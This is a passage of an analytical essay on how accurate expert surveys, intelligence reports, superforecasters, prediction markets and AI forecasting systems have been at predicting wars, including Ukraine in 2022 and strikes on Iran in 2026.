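The officials made larger errors when they thought a statement was true than when they thought it was false. A 90% answer was 33 points too high on average, and a 10% answer was 22 points too low. Friedman's wording of the statements could have caused this difference, so he tested pairs of opposite statements. Some officials estimated the chance that the jihadist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than Islamic State since 2010, and others estimated the chance that Islamic State had killed more than Boko Haram. Officials were randomly assigned to one version, so the two average answers should add up to about 100%.

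The probabilities that security practitioners gave to a statement and to its opposite added up to 110% on average across 280 questions, and exceeded 100% for 244 of them. People seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Some may also just agree with what they read.

The same tendency would lead more experts to say yes to a question about war. If it adds five points to each estimate, half of the ten-point excess, removing it would noticeably lower the Atlantic Council's figures. In the earlier model, where people say yes if their estimate is above 50%, lowering the typical estimate by the equivalent of a move from 55% to 50% reduces the share expecting a world war from 41% to about 33%, and the share expecting a Chinese attempt on Taiwan from 70% to about 63%.

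Overconfidence would not change those shares if respondents answered yes whenever their estimate exceeded 50%. It pushes estimates away from 50% without moving them across it, so someone who should say 60% but says 85% answers yes either way. With a lower threshold, overconfidence would reduce the number of yes answers, because someone who should say 30% might say 10%. Friedman's main finding therefore matters most for surveys that ask for numbers, like PS21's, and his smaller finding about opposite statements for yes-or-no surveys.

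The size of the effect on rare events is hard to guess. If people add five points to a 5% estimate, it becomes 10%. If they instead raise the odds by the same proportion as in a move from 50% to 55%, it becomes only 6%. The total of 110% does not show which is closer to the truth. The tendency can't be overwhelming, since only 14% of scholars expected Russia to intervene in Ukraine when TRIP asked them in 2014.

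Survey organisers could easily measure the effect of question wording by asking half of their respondents whether there will be another world war by 2036, and the other half whether the world will get through to 2036 without one. If 41% said yes to the first question and 65% to the second, the 6 points above 100% would be due to the wording.

### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

Intelligence analysts have more time than Friedman's officials had, and they have to defend their conclusions. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) analyzes 1,514 forecasts from reports on the Middle East and Africa that a Canadian government unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. In the internal versions, the analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, such as a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to start an offensive war within six months.

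These analysts did very well. They were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.074. A forecaster who always gave the base rate would have scored 0.240. Their main fault was underconfidence. The correction that best fits their results turns a forecast of 75% into about 90%, and one of 25% into about 10%. They were most cautious about difficult subjects and those that mattered most to policymakers.

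The sample leaves out some weaker forecasts. Analysts gave no number to about 16% of their forecasts because they had used vague words like "could", and about a fifth of the numerical ones had no clear outcome. But when Mandel and Barnes added either group back under cautious assumptions, the score was still below 0.10. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a later study of 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, again found very good calibration with some underconfidence.

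American reports have a more mixed record. Miller (2021) checked 199 judgments about which countries wanted nuclear weapons, taken from secret American estimates written between 1957 and 1966. Almost 80% were correct, but the early ones were much less accurate. According to the counts in the *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*, analysts were right in only 6 of the 14 judgments they stated as certain in 1957 and 1958, and in 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966. Brier scores calculated from the appendix's counts improved from 0.38 to 0.12 (lower is better).

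Most of the early errors were false alarms. In the 1950s the estimates wrongly attributed nuclear ambitions to seven countries, including Canada, Sweden and Japan, at least twice each. Half a century later, the experts in Senator Lugar's survey made the same kind of mistake by expecting too many new nuclear powers. But the American analysts improved very quickly, and Miller concludes that they learned from their failures. He considers other explanations, such as the spy satellites that began work in 1959, but the satellites mostly photographed countries other than those on which the estimates improved. The 199 judgments he studied are slightly weaker evidence than their number suggests, because forty of them concern just West Germany and Japan.

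The least favorable results come from 99 forecasts in 41 American intelligence reports published between 2012 and 2014. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked five experienced analysts to read them and state the probability each report implied. If we take the midpoint of each probability band, the analysts' answers implied that about 43 of the 99 events would happen, but only about 18 did. Of the 29 events with an implied chance of around 30%, only one happened.

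Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, doubts that these numbers reflect the reports' forecasts. Readers wrote down their own forecasts just before reading each report, and these correlated strongly (0.52) with the forecasts they then attributed to it. Their own forecasts were also more accurate, which is odd if the reports' authors were among the leading experts on their subjects. For 22 of the 83 questions with two or more readers, interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points. These are good objections, but a report that one official reads as 20% and another as 70% still hasn't communicated its forecast clearly.

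| Judgments | Average Brier score | Low estimates that came true | High estimates that came true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman: officials' quick answers | 0.280 | 32% (estimate: 10%) | 57% (estimate: 90%) |
| Stastny and Lehner: American reports | 0.252 | 21% (estimate: 0–20%) | 60% (estimate: 80–100%) |
| Miller: American nuclear estimates, all years | 0.18 | 14% (estimate: 20%) | 81% (estimate: 95%) |
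| Mandel and Barnes: Canadian reports | 0.074 | close to 0% (estimate: 10%) | close to 100% (estimate: 90%) |

### Tetlock's experts

The best-known study of political forecasting is *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), for which the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting and checking forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. For each question, they rated three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10. In a piece also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins gives the example of whether a government would lose ground, keep its position or strengthen it at the next election. The total was 82,361 questions according to Journal of Accountancy, and some 28,000 predictions according to Cato Unbound. The first number is about three times the second, so it probably counts each outcome separately.

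In Cato Unbound, Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. Experts forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields, though both did better than undergraduates. Experts who relied on one big idea did worst, while those who drew on many sources and doubted their own conclusions did better. According to a review of Tetlock and Gardner's later book *Superforecasting*, about 15% of the events that experts gave little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not.

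The experts also overestimated the probability that the status quo would change. CXO Advisory, an investment-research firm, reports in its summary of the book that specialists exaggerated the likelihood of rare events more than non-specialists did. This finding bears most directly on surveys about war, because a war between great powers would be both rare and a very large change. The simple rule that beat the experts would have correctly predicted continued peace between the great powers every year since 1953, but it would never warn of a war.

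The economist Bryan Caplan objects in *Tackling Tetlock* that Tetlock deliberately chose difficult, controversial questions and avoided any that experts would consider stupid, so experts had few chances to show what they knew and laymen did not. This is a fair defence of expertise in general, but it does little to support war surveys, because whether China will attack Taiwan within ten years is the kind of difficult, controversial question that Tetlock asked.

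### Why the Canadian analysts did so much better

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, offer an explanation for the difference between Tetlock's experts and the Canadian analysts. They point out that 96% of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year, whereas Tetlock's experts did worst on forecasts that often ran for five years or more. The experts were also anonymous, while the analysts had to defend their forecasts to their managers.

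The questions may also have been easier. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were almost certain and were right. Tetlock and Mellers compare this to forecasting the weather in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, rather than in St Louis. In a later study, Mandel and Barnes found no support for the idea that easy topics explained most of the analysts' skill. Part of their evidence was that the analysts did equally well on the key judgments that reports highlight. Key judgments are unlikely to be trivial, so this answers part of the objection, but an important question can still have an obvious answer.

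Analysts also have more control over what they forecast. A Canadian analyst who had no idea whether a government would fall could omit the subject, or write that the government "could" fall without giving a number. Friedman's officials had to give a probability for every statement, even when they had no basis for one. This difference explains part of the gap between 0.280 and 0.074.

Managers and colleagues reviewed the Canadian forecasts, and Friedman suggests that an organisation's procedures may correct its members' natural overconfidence, or even overcorrect it. That is plausible, but review isn't enough on its own. Analysts from several agencies contributed to the reports that Stastny and Lehner studied, and a senior board supervised the nuclear estimates that were so wrong in 1957 and 1958. If Miller is right, the change after 1958 came from analysts learning from their mistakes. Few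 organisations let their analysts do this systematically. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, note that most intelligence organisations do not track the accuracy of their forecasts.

Accountability can also distort a forecast. As Tetlock and Mellers observe, the Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, but politicians and the public usually don't. Analysts whose only mistake was to miss a third world war could have excellent scores and would still be disgraced. An official who expects to be blamed for a missed war has a good reason to forecast war too often.

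People who answer war surveys work under conditions much closer to those of Friedman's officials and Tetlock's experts than to those of the Canadian analysts. They answer quickly, without review and usually anonymously, and the questions often cover the next ten years. The Canadian results show that people with similar knowledge can do far better on shorter-term and perhaps easier questions, but not that survey answers are accurate. Many survey respondents do have the modest advantage of knowing their subject well, whereas Friedman asked colonels about oil exports and refugees. Still, Tetlock's experts did no better on questions in their own fields.

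### Why none of these curves can correct a forecast of war

Readers who know a group's past errors can try to correct its new forecasts. If officials' 90% forecasts come true 57% of the time, a reader could replace every 90% with 57%. Statisticians call this recalibration, and it works well when the new questions resemble the old ones. Friedman recommends a version of it to practitioners, advising anyone who thinks an outcome is unlikely to put the chance closer to 40% than to 10%.

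This advice would be badly wrong for great-power war. Suppose an expert gives such a war a 10% chance in the next decade. Friedman's curve raises this to 32%. If the chance had been 32% in every decade since the Korean War, there would have been only about a 6% chance of 73 years without a great-power war. The curve is also inconsistent. An expert who gives war a 10% chance gives peace a 90% chance, which the curve lowers to 57%, leaving 43% for war. The corrected chance of war is therefore 32% or 43%, depending on whether one applies the curve to the chance of war or the chance of peace.

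The Canadian results would change the forecast in the opposite direction. The formula that Mandel and Barnes fitted to their data is

corrected probability = *p*^2.2 / (*p*^2.2 + (1 − *p*)^2.2),

where *p* is the original forecast. This turns 10% into 0.8%, a fortieth of what Friedman's curve gives. On the analysts' own scale the nearest value is 0, so a 10% chance of war would become no chance at all. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to borrow the correction without first studying their own forecasts.

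These curves don't transfer mainly because they depend on how often the events in the sample happen. In Friedman's pairs of opposite statements, one of the two was normally true, so an official who saw one at random had about an even chance of seeing a true one. Suppose that half of all his statements were true. A 10% answer then lowered the odds that a statement was true from even to about 1 to 2 (32 to 68), which makes it weak evidence that the statement was false. If a 10% answer were equally weak evidence about great-power war, it should roughly halve the odds of war too. The record since 1953 suggests a 6% chance of war per decade, which a 10% answer would lower to about 3%, less than a tenth of the 32% from the curve. On the same reasoning, even a 90% answer would raise the chance only to about 8%.

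Those figures are not a better correction, because they rest on the assumption that experts answer questions about war as if wars were as common as true statements in a quiz. Most experts know that great-power wars are rare. An expert who starts from 6% and says 10% has seen some reason to raise the estimate, and cutting it to 3% would turn a warning into a reassurance. If experts have already allowed for the rarity of war, their 10% may need no correction, but a test about defence budgets cannot show how far they have done so.

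The same caution applies to Tetlock's result that 15% of the events experts judged nearly impossible happened. One of the three outcomes he offered for each question had to occur, so the average outcome had a one-in-three chance. The base rate for a great-power war within ten years is much lower.

Of these studies, Stastny and Lehner's covers the events closest in rarity to a great-power war, since only about 18% of them happened. Forecasts below 40% averaged about 22%, and about 10% of those events happened. This suggests lowering experts' estimates of rare events by about half, whereas Friedman's curve would raise them. But it rests on only 48 questions, five of which resolved yes, and on probabilities that did not appear in the original reports. Better evidence would require many forecasts of rare events from people who gave the probabilities themselves.

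## Do superforecasters and prediction markets do better on questions of war?

Forecasting tournaments come closest to providing that evidence, because every participant gives numerical forecasts and is scored on them. They have shown convincingly that some people and methods forecast world events better than others over a few months. But only a minority of the questions concern war, and no great-power war has occurred to test the winners' forecasts.

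### How the Good Judgment Project worked

The Good Judgment Project's questions were short and specific, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities as often as they liked during that time. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years, when the project tested its methods in experiments. In the first year, it randomly assigned about 1,600 volunteers to different conditions. Some had 45 minutes of training in reasoning about scenarios or probabilities, and others had none. Some worked alone, some could see other people's forecasts, and some shared information in teams. Everyone who answered enough questions received $150 regardless of accuracy, so the only reward for accuracy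 was a place on a leaderboard.

In the second year, the project put the 60 best forecasters into five teams of superforecasters. Their scores didn't slip back towards the average, as they should have if the forecasters had just been lucky. The table gives second-year Brier scores for questions that were open for at least a month, halved to fit the 0-to-1 scale used here.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
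|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Trained, working alone | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Trained, in ordinary teams | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters did about as well in the first week a question was open as untrained people working alone did in the final week. Their skill therefore helped about as much as all the news that arrived in between. But trained people in ordinary teams did better in the final week than superforecasters had in the first, so a recent forecast from a decent team can be better than an old one from an excellent team.

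The project then combined the individual forecasts using a formula that pushed the average away from 50% and gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had been accurate or had worked hard. In their later review, Mellers and colleagues report that this aggregate was as much as 60% more accurate than a simple average of forecasts from a control group. They also found that how often people updated their forecasts predicted accuracy better than anything else they did. Rounding superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest ten points made them less accurate, so the Council on Foreign Relations' three-step scale probably loses information that at least some respondents have.

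In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers and colleagues (2015) report on 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. Participants needed a university degree to enter, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training. Mellers and colleagues describe them as above average in both intelligence and political knowledge.

### Did they beat analysts with access to secrets?

A popular claim is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence officers who could read classified information. It dates from 2013, when somebody leaked early results to the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius. The best-known evidence for it is an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein and three colleagues. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) examines that paper in detail. Goldstein's paper compares the Good Judgment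 Project's best aggregate with a prediction market for American intelligence staff, and the aggregate's Brier score was 35% lower (0.15 against 0.23).

According to *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022), the intelligence market ran on a classified network from 2010 to 2020 and collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people, who traded with points instead of money.

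However, the comparison did not include a group made up only of superforecasters, as a representative of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, confirmed to the reviewers. The winning aggregate drew on a much larger pool that included both superforecasters and ordinary forecasters, and it used a better method of combining forecasts than the analysts had. Whether the project's volunteers beat the analysts depended on how the researchers combined the volunteers' forecasts. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, and a simple average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market. Nobody has put the analysts' individual probabilities through the winning formula, so we don't know how much of the 35% would remain.

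Goldstein's team chose the formula after seeing the results of about twenty methods, which biases the comparison in its favour, although several others were within 2% of it. The scoring rule may also have helped the volunteers a little. It averaged each person's score over the days a question stayed open. If a war breaks out on the second day, the first day's forecast makes up half the score, but if the question runs for 100 peaceful days, it makes up 1%. Forecasters can therefore gain by starting with too high a probability and lowering it later. This flaw particularly affects questions about whether a war will begin by some date, and the markets used a rule without it.

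The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered, either. One commenter on the review, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for governments, pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the rouble for fun. The reviewers found only one study that compared a crowd of skilled forecasters with a crowd of experts and combined each group's forecasts in comparable ways. That study, which was unpublished, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%.

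Samotin and colleagues also report that the intelligence market was more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. But that comparison relies on probabilities that Stastny and Lehner had other analysts infer from the reports, so it has all the problems that Mandel pointed out. Overall, the evidence favors scored, frequently updated and well-combined forecasts over ordinary reports and simple averages, but it is much weaker on whether talented amateurs know more than experts.

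### Ukraine in 2022

The blog Astral Codex Ten compared several forecasting platforms a few days after Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. That comparison, the blog's earlier post *Mantic Monday*, and a post about Metaculus titled *900 Forecasters on Whether Russia Will Invade Ukraine* together give a fairly good record of what forecasters believed and when.

| Date in 2022 | Platform | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
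|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Metaculus | 44% | 0.31 |
| 2 February | Metaculus | 49% | 0.26 |
| About 14 February | Several larger platforms | 48–60% | 0.27–0.16 |
| About 14 February | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| About 14 February | Insight Prediction | 22% | 0.61 |
| About 18 February | Metaculus, weighted by past accuracy | 65% | 0.12 |
| About 18 February | Metaculus, plain median | 79% | 0.04 |

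The platforms used slightly different deadlines and definitions of an invasion, so small gaps between their forecasts mean little. At the end of January, Metaculus was doing no better than a coin toss, and the scholars in TRIP's poll, which closed that day, were doing no worse than Metaculus. Under the model used earlier, the 56% of scholars who answered yes correspond to a median estimate of about 54%, although their question also covered smaller attacks, which made it easier to say yes. The platforms became more accurate than the scholars in February, because their forecasters could respond to new warnings and troop movements after the poll had closed.

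Giving more weight to the forecasters with the best records made the Metaculus forecast worse in this case. The superforecasters at Good Judgment don't seem to have done better than Metaculus either, though Astral Codex Ten could not tell whether that was due to the wording of the questions. One invasion is far too little evidence to overturn the results of a tournament with hundreds of questions, but it suggests that people who are very good at forecasting in general are not especially good at predicting wars.

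A high final forecast is less impressive if the question closed after the event. The page for the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022* (2021) shows a final forecast of 88.5% from 174 people, but the question closed on 28 February, four days after the invasion began.

Updating can also make a forecast worse. In mid-February, forecasters gave Russia about a 30% chance of taking Kyiv if it invaded. On the first day of the war, the Metaculus forecast that Kyiv would fall by 1 April reached 90%, and a few days later it was still 69%. Kyiv did not fall, so the mid-February forecast had a squared error of 0.09 and the first-day forecast had one of 0.81, though their deadlines may have differed. Like the experts, the crowd had overestimated the Russian army, and dramatic news made the mistake bigger.

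The weeks after the invasion also allow a rare comparison of estimates of nuclear risk. In mid-March, the median rating in TRIP's poll implied a 10% chance of a Russian nuclear attack in Ukraine within a month. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022) reports that on 24 March, 13 of the site's best forecasters put the chance of a nuclear detonation in Ukraine at 1% or less for the rest of the year, which is about ninety times lower per month than the poll's figure. The forecasters gave a 0.35% chance that Russia and the United States would each launch at least 100 warheads at the other in 2022.

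The forecasters' estimates are much easier to believe than the scholars', and the forecasters had discussed their reasons at length. The outcome is only weak evidence in their favour, though, because a month without a nuclear attack was just 1.1 times as likely under their estimates as under the scholars'. The forecasters also had little track record on war. By then Metaculus had resolved 865 questions, but only 20 were about armed conflict and three about nuclear threats.

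### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The real-money sites PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi had avoided the question of whether Russia would invade Ukraine. By 2025, betting on war was common. We Are The Mighty's *Gamblers on Polymarket predicted the latest Israel-Iran conflict* reports that Polymarket put the chance of an Israeli strike on Iran that June at 88%. That figure means little without a date, because it would be much more impressive a month before the attack than an hour before. The article also repeats a claim that Polymarket's prices are right about 91% of the time a month ahead.

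That kind of accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, point out that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets end in No, so someone who always said no would be right that often without ever warning of anything.

Before the American strike on Iran on 28 February 2026, Polymarket traders correctly judged that a strike was likely that year, but they expected it later. One week before the strike, Polymarket had 25 open contracts on whether the United States would strike by various dates. Traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by the end of February, 63% by the end of March and 75% by the end of December. Of the 18 contracts that eventually paid out, only eight were above 50% then. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported that on 23 February traders saw a 13% chance of a strike by 27 February.

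One day ahead, the market price was on the right side of 50% for 56% of 208 unscheduled events in various conflicts. It was right for all 51 central-bank decisions, whose dates were known in advance. The 56% figure covers only events that happened, so it doesn't measure false alarms, and it counts a 40% forecast as a failure even if 40% was the right probability. Fan and colleagues avoid both problems in a second test, which scores whole series of contracts with different deadlines, including contracts for events that never happened. They find that prices contain information, but only about an eighth of it concerns when an event will happen, while the rest concerns whether it will happen at all.

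Prices like these are a better guide to whether a confrontation is serious than to when fighting will start. They are still useful to a forecaster who wants an estimate for the coming year.

### Taiwan and the United States

Nobody's forecasts of an attack on Taiwan have had a real test, because China has not attacked. Platforms that gave an attack a low probability in past years were right, but so were the 69% of scholars who told the TRIP survey in early 2022 that China would not use force within a year.

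The Polymarket and Metaculus forecasts about war between the United States and China are much lower than the headline figures from expert surveys. Polymarket's 7% was for any exchange of force in 2026, and Metaculus's 15% for a war before 2035 works out to a little under 2% a year. These questions differ from the Atlantic Council's, so neither the gap nor a peaceful 2026 would show that the experts were wrong.

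### What is wrong with war markets?

For great-power war, the worst problem with markets is that bets on distant and unlikely events tie up money for years. Suppose the true chance of such a war within ten years is 2%, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. A dollar paid in ten years is then worth 68 cents today, and a contract that pays a dollar if there is no war is worth 98% of that, or about 66 cents. The "yes" and "no" contracts together cost a dollar, so buying "no" makes financial sense only if "yes" costs more than about 34 cents. Buying "yes" makes sense only if it costs less than 1.4 cents. Between those prices almost nobody would trade, so any market estimate from 1.4% to 34% could persist.

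Over one year, the same calculation gives a range of about 2% to 6%, which is much less serious. Polymarket's market on a clash in 2026 had about nine months left when it stood at 7%, and betting against a clash would have earned more than a bond only if the true chance was below about 4%. Paying interest on stakes largely removes this problem, but a trader who correctly bets on a nuclear war may still not survive to collect the winnings.

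Play-money markets have the same weakness. In early 2022, Manifold gave the actor Dwayne Johnson a 15% chance of winning the next presidential election. Astral Codex Ten explained that nobody wanted to lock up their stake for three years to earn 15% by betting against him.

Thin trading is a problem for only some war markets. Insight Prediction, which gave 22% for Ukraine, was a new site that claimed to have $93,000 invested. Traders had put more than $372 million through Polymarket's contracts on an American strike on Iran by 23 February 2026, but that doesn't make the price on a neglected question about a world war in the 2030s more reliable. Even busy markets can be biased. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that prices on political questions at Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, which would make a price of 7% too high. But most political questions are not about war,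 and the size of the error varies with the platform and the time left.

Military action also gives insiders an unusual advantage, because a few people know the date of an attack and the public learns it only when the attack begins. *ForesightFlow* (2026) lists the strike on Iran and the American operation in Venezuela in January 2026 among the documented cases. Research cited by Fan and colleagues found that six new accounts made about $1.2 million from bets placed in the hours before the strike on Iran. CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026) reports that one group of suspicious accounts won 98% of its bets. A Bloomberg analysis, summarised in 杨 (Yang)'s *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元*, flagged $45 million of unusual trades related to the war. American prosecutors have charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the fall of Venezuela's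 leader, Nicolás Maduro.

Rose (2026), in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran*, finds such trading repulsive but argues that it makes markets better predictors, since people who know the answer reveal it by betting. This is right in principle, but the benefit seems small. Insiders who bet a few hours before an attack don't make the price a week earlier any more accurate. Fan and colleagues found no group of accounts whose trades helped to predict events within days better than the current price alone. Other traders may also leave if they expect to lose to insiders, and a government could place bets to mislead its enemy.

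Polymarket says it has changed its rules to ban trading on stolen secrets and has referred nearly 100 accounts to the authorities. Traders can open anonymous accounts and split their bets among them, so it is hard to know how much this has helped.

A price can also reflect doubts about the rules. One Polymarket contract asked whether the United States and Iran would reach a permanent peace deal by 15 June 2026. The price was 12% on 14 June when Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal, and it was above 80% within six hours. Traders argued for three days over whether the announcement counted, and then the contract paid out. But such disputes seem to be uncommon. Fan and colleagues dated conflict events from news reports, and their dates implied the same result as the platform's for 98% of the contracts. A contract on a first clash between great powers might be harder to settle, because both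 governments could have reasons to hide their losses.

Many people object to war markets on principle, because traders profit from other people's deaths and someone who can order an attack can also bet on it. The best reply is that good forecasts do not require betting. The Good Judgment Project's polls, in which people stated probabilities and received scores, were more accurate than its markets. A poll can still suffer from leaks and disputes over wording, but it ties up no money and gives nobody a financial stake in a war. Polls also suit governments better because, as the Lowy Institute notes, officials can't bet real money on their own secrets, and play-money markets tend to be less accurate outside sport.

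Governments have been reluctant to use either method. One interviewee estimated that reports cited the classified market only 10 to 20 times during its existence. Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 security professionals, of whom 60% blamed bureaucratic politics and 56% blamed a lack of interest in probabilities.

### Where AI forecasters stand

AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, the main public test, which uses questions about events that have not yet happened. In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). A month later, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported a system whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. By July 2026, several systems had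 reached that level on the public leaderboard, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the test compares forecasts from improving machines with those superforecasters made in 2024. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026. In a separate series of contests, professional forecasters beat the bots in all four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* says they still lead individual bots.

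Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Many of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the market's price with each question. Of 527 human and AI forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 did worse than they would have by copying the price. None reliably did better, though the superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest to doing so. The price is therefore hard for any person or machine to improve on when a question has an active market.

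Some of ForecastBench's other questions come from ACLED, a database of armed conflict, according to Epoch AI. AI systems are therefore scored on conflict, but the headline results combine these scores with those on other topics, such as share prices. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tests language models on a conflict that began after their training, so they could not simply remember what happened, but it covers only that one conflict. AI may be more useful for forecasting thousands of small clashes and crises, which would provide the large sample of rare events that human forecasters have never had time to cover.

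### From border clashes to great powers

For a question about the next few months, such as whether American and Chinese forces will exchange fire this year, a good forecasting platform or a busy prediction market deserves more weight than a survey. Its forecasters state probabilities and can react to a mobilisation the day it starts, and combining their forecasts cancels out some of their mistakes. A great-power war would probably follow a visible crisis, and forecasts would probably rise during it, as they did in February 2022. Nobody has measured how often they would rise as far in a crisis that ended peacefully.

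The advantage is less certain for a war that is years away. Even on the Good Judgment Project's short-term questions, superforecasters' relative lead was smaller when the outcome was further off. Their error score was 73% lower than that of untrained people working alone in a question's last week, but only 46% lower in its first week. Frequent updating cannot improve a ten-year forecast that is needed today. The project's formula for combining forecasts could even make them worse, because it was fitted to ordinary political questions. Applied to great-power war, it might turn a group's 10% into 4% even if everyone in the group had the same evidence.

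## Does forecasting skill over months carry over to decades?

Most of the evidence that some people forecast world events better than others comes from questions that close within one to six months, as Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* The few studies of longer forecasts have found skill on some subjects, but they are much less helpful for deciding whose estimate of the probability of a catastrophic war to believe.

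### Twenty-five-year forecasts of new nuclear powers and new borders

While working on *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last deadline passed in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated how likely 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the claim with a test explosion. The 1997 group also estimated the likelihood of 40 possible border changes, through secession, war or negotiation. Four people in the first group and eleven in the second were specialists in nuclear weapons, and nine in the second were specialists in secession, civil war or border disputes. The rest were well-educated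 generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and answered in steps of ten percentage points.

| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| New nuclear powers: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| New nuclear powers: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| New nuclear powers: "no change" every time | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
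| Border changes: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Border changes: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Border changes: "no change" every time | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate rule assigns every case a probability equal to how often such changes actually happened. It is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance, but the nuclear specialists beat it easily over 10 and 25 years. For the 25-year period, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to the others, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. When the specialists gave a country a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

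This result depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and two of them appear in both surveys. The significance tests treat 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases, so they make the specialists' advantage look more certain than it is.

The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, although both groups beat the base-rate rule. This is the more discouraging result for forecasting war, because several of the changes were made by force, including those in Georgia and Ukraine. The forecasts of border change were also slightly too low on average, while those of proliferation were too high (about 18% over 25 years, when 12% of the candidates changed status). Other experts also overestimated proliferation when they told Senator Lugar to expect many new nuclear powers, and underestimated border change when they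 doubted that Russia would invade Ukraine.

Scores got worse over longer periods in both subjects, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder to forecast by any method, including the base-rate rule. The nuclear specialists' error was about two thirds lower than the rule's over 10 years and one half lower over 25. On borders, the subject closer to war, both groups' error was about a third lower than the rule's over 5 and 10 years but only about a tenth lower over 25, so most of their measurable skill had gone by then.

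Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to these scores and extended it. On that curve, forecasts of border changes would become no better than always saying 50% after slightly more than 50 years, and the nuclear specialists would still beat that standard after 100. Three time horizons are too few to support such a long projection. Always saying 50% is also a very poor forecast for a rare event, so beating it is little evidence of skill. The researchers acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small samples.

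The 1997 group also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists said 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had, they would have scored worse, especially under a logarithmic scoring rule.

Specialists and generalists gave almost the same forecasts for the whole century up to 2097, at 40% and 42%. A 5% risk per decade compounds to 40% over ten decades, but a 13% risk compounds to 75%. Averages of many people's forecasts don't compound exactly, and some generalists may have expected the danger to fade. But people also tend to raise their estimates too little when a question covers a longer period, which probably explains part of the gap between 42% and 75%. The yearly risk implied by a forecast can therefore depend on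 how many years the question covers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

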